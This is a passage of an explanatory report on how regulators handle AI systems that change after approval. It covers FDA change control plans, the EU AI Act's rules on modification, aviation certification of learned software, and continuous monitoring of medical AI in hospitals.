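Once the new machine has passed, the maker updates the instructions, tells users and releases the change without a new application. If it then used the same images to train the software to recognise a collapsed lung, it would have to apply again, even if the software did this just as well, because the plan did not mention it. It would probably also have to apply again if it made a planned change using a method the plan did not describe. In the FDA's example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings,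 as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. A maker that ignores its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

The maker of Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has retrained it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

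### Why do so few devices have a plan?

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a study in JAMA Health Forum, examined how often makers use this option. Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan, according to Eglovitch's (2026) summary, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In 72% of the plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for telling users. They call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and think unidentified barriers remain.

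Excessive caution could be one barrier, but timing also explains part of the result. The FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024, when two of the study's three years were almost over. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counts 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, which would leave about 28 for 2025. If the FDA authorised about the same number of AI devices each year, roughly 10% had a plan in 2025, compared with fewer than 3% in the two years before. This estimate is rough because the two counts may use different definitions, but *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found a similar pattern, with 22 of 34 plans dating from 2025.

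A maker can also have good reasons not to want a plan. It has to design the tests before it knows which changes will be worth making, and it usually needs a new application to alter the plan later. Small changes that wouldn't require a new application don't need a plan. A company that expects one major update in five years might reasonably apply for approval once that update is ready.

There is some support for blaming the regulator. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) says that, in manufacturers' experience, a plan's flexibility depends on what the authorities will accept. One of these researchers works for Philips, which makes medical devices. The JAMA figures can't settle the matter because they count only the plans the FDA authorised. It would help to know how many plans manufacturers withdrew or cut back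 during review.

### The European Union's exception for learning

The EU's AI Act, which covers many fields besides medicine, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European research centre CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose.

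Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Under Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, the original assessment must also have covered them. This is similar to the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's description of the changes must be. A provider might write that its system "will adapt to new applicants", or specify the largest permitted change in the error rate for each group of applicants. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines.

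CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. Its personnel department regularly retrains the software on the past year's applications, which slightly changes how well it works for different demographic groups. Alternatively, the department lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides. It is unclear whether either change is substantial. This matters to the retailer because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties, including the new assessment.

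The Act also deals with systems whose outputs affect what they learn next. A provider must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The fraud system described earlier, which ended up investigating only car claims, had this problem. The Act lets the provider choose the remedy. An insurer could, for example, investigate a random sample of all claims every month, whatever the system recommends.

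None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment came into force on 27 July and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

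According to Modulos, which sells software for AI governance, systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider can therefore avoid the new duties by launching early and changing little. This favours leaving systems unchanged, even those with known faults that would take a significant redesign to correct.

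In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans to the EU's separate law on medical devices, and legislators were still negotiating the proposal in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the idea, but say that such plans cover only changes a maker can anticipate, and that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate them.

### Certifying aircraft software

Aviation regulators have more reason to be strict, because flying is already extremely safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, puts the risk of a fatal accident on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

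Engineers achieve this partly by writing down what each component must do, designing it to meet those requirements, and checking the finished system against them. Aviation has its own software standard, DO-178C. In many industries, engineers also prepare a safety case, which sets out the evidence that a system will be safe in the conditions they expect. As the National Academies point out, this works only if the system is used in conditions similar to those the engineers considered during design.

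Learned software is hard to fit into this process. An engineer can write a requirement that a warning must sound below a certain speed, find the code responsible and test it. But a neural network that recognises runways gets its rules from labelled photographs, and nobody writes a requirement for each of its weights. Testing it on 100,000 more photographs shows how often it is right on similar ones, but is much weaker evidence of how it will do on a runway half covered in snow if none of the photographs show one. The engineers may not know which conditions the photographs leave out.

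If the network also learned in flight, the safety case would describe software that the aircraft was no longer using, which is the expiry problem that Barez describes. Two aircraft of the same model could start to behave differently. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) dealt only with models that developers finish training before approval, and left learning in flight for later. A manufacturer can still use what its aircraft record to retrain the network on the ground, then test the new version and seek approval for it before any aircraft uses it.

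### Three things a regulator could approve

| What the regulator approves | What may change without a new application | Who checks the changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | Minor details | The regulator, before release | Corrections are slow, and the product goes out of date |
| A range of changes | Whatever the plan describes | The maker, using tests the regulator has accepted | Nobody can plan for every useful change |
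| A product under continuous supervision | Anything that keeps performance within agreed limits | The maker and the operator, during use | Checking is expensive, and some harm may come before the alarm |

Even a fixed product needs some supervision, because the patients and equipment around it change. The FDA collects reports of adverse events, such as a device injuring someone, but Afdideh and colleagues note that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event. Each missed diagnosis may look like an ordinary error, so nobody reports that such errors have become more common.

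Update logs would make this kind of decline easier to trace. Carvalho recommends that makers record every change, with its date and justification. If a hospital noticed in June that its software had begun to miss more fractures, it could check whether the maker had installed an update in May. However, the public summaries of radiology plans reviewed in *Evaluating Transparency* included nothing about continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. A maker may have given the FDA this information in confidence, but that would not make it available to hospitals.

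Under continuous certification, a system would keep its approval only while recent measurements stayed within agreed limits. The draft Profile for bank agents, which expires after a month, is one version of this. AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues propose, could supply the measurements for a medical device. Whenever new data arrives, it retrains the model and approves the result, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. It also checks the version in use and raises an alarm if that version seems to be at risk.

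The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis. The original model detected 72.3% of cases. One retrained version detected 70.2%, which was above the fixed minimum but more than 1.5 points below the original, so AEGIS sent it for review. Another, trained on deliberately corrupted data, detected only 42.8%. AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the version in use, which had also failed on the corrupted data. These tests show that the decision rules work as intended, but not that the limits were the right ones, and the researchers describe their figures as illustrative.

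A test with real differences between two hospitals is better evidence. With batches of 500 patients, AEGIS flagged every batch from the other hospital and raised no false alarms about patients from the original one. But it checks only for changes in the patients' data, so it would miss concept drift, such as the effect of the new drug in the earlier hospital example.

### Who does the supervising?

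Continuous supervision can move work from the regulator and the maker to the hospital. The maker can retrain the model but often depends on hospital staff to find out what happened to each patient, investigate alarms and report problems. In *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association encourages hospitals to watch these devices more closely. It cites a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so a hospital that buys a device early may be the one to discover its faults.

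Small hospitals would find this hardest. A hospital that treats 50 relevant patients a month would need ten months to collect the 500 that AEGIS needed to detect every shift. It could pool its results with those of other hospitals, but the combined figures might hide a problem that affects only its own patients. Other small operators would have the same difficulty. For example, a shop that hires 20 people a year can't measure whether its recruitment software has become less fair.

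In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) proposes limiting extra supervision to devices that are both unpredictable and able to cause significant harm. Other devices would remain under the general safety rules for medical devices. This would save a lot of work, but someone would still have to decide which devices are unpredictable, and a device that learns could move between the two groups.

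Some checks are hard for anyone but the hospital to make. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate when suggesting anaesthetic doses. A third monitors patients after surgery for signs that they are getting worse, and its alarm is more sensitive for those at high risk. The fourth uses the third system's warnings to help allocate beds.

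The company behind the risk estimates then releases an update that makes them more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows an approved change plan, so it probably needs no new assessment. But suppose the alarm is more sensitive for patients with an estimated risk above 10%. If an 80-year-old's estimate falls from 12% to a more accurate 9%, the alarm becomes less sensitive for that patient. The alarm's maker had tuned it to the old estimates, so it may now react too late, even though nobody has changed the alarm itself.

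Each company can show that its own product meets its requirements, but all four systems run together only at the hospital, so the hospital would have to test the new risk estimates with the alarm before using them on patients. The FDA's 2024 guidance suggests that makers consider whether users can read about an update before installing it and whether they can decline it. This hospital would need to be able to do both, and would need enough notice to run the test.
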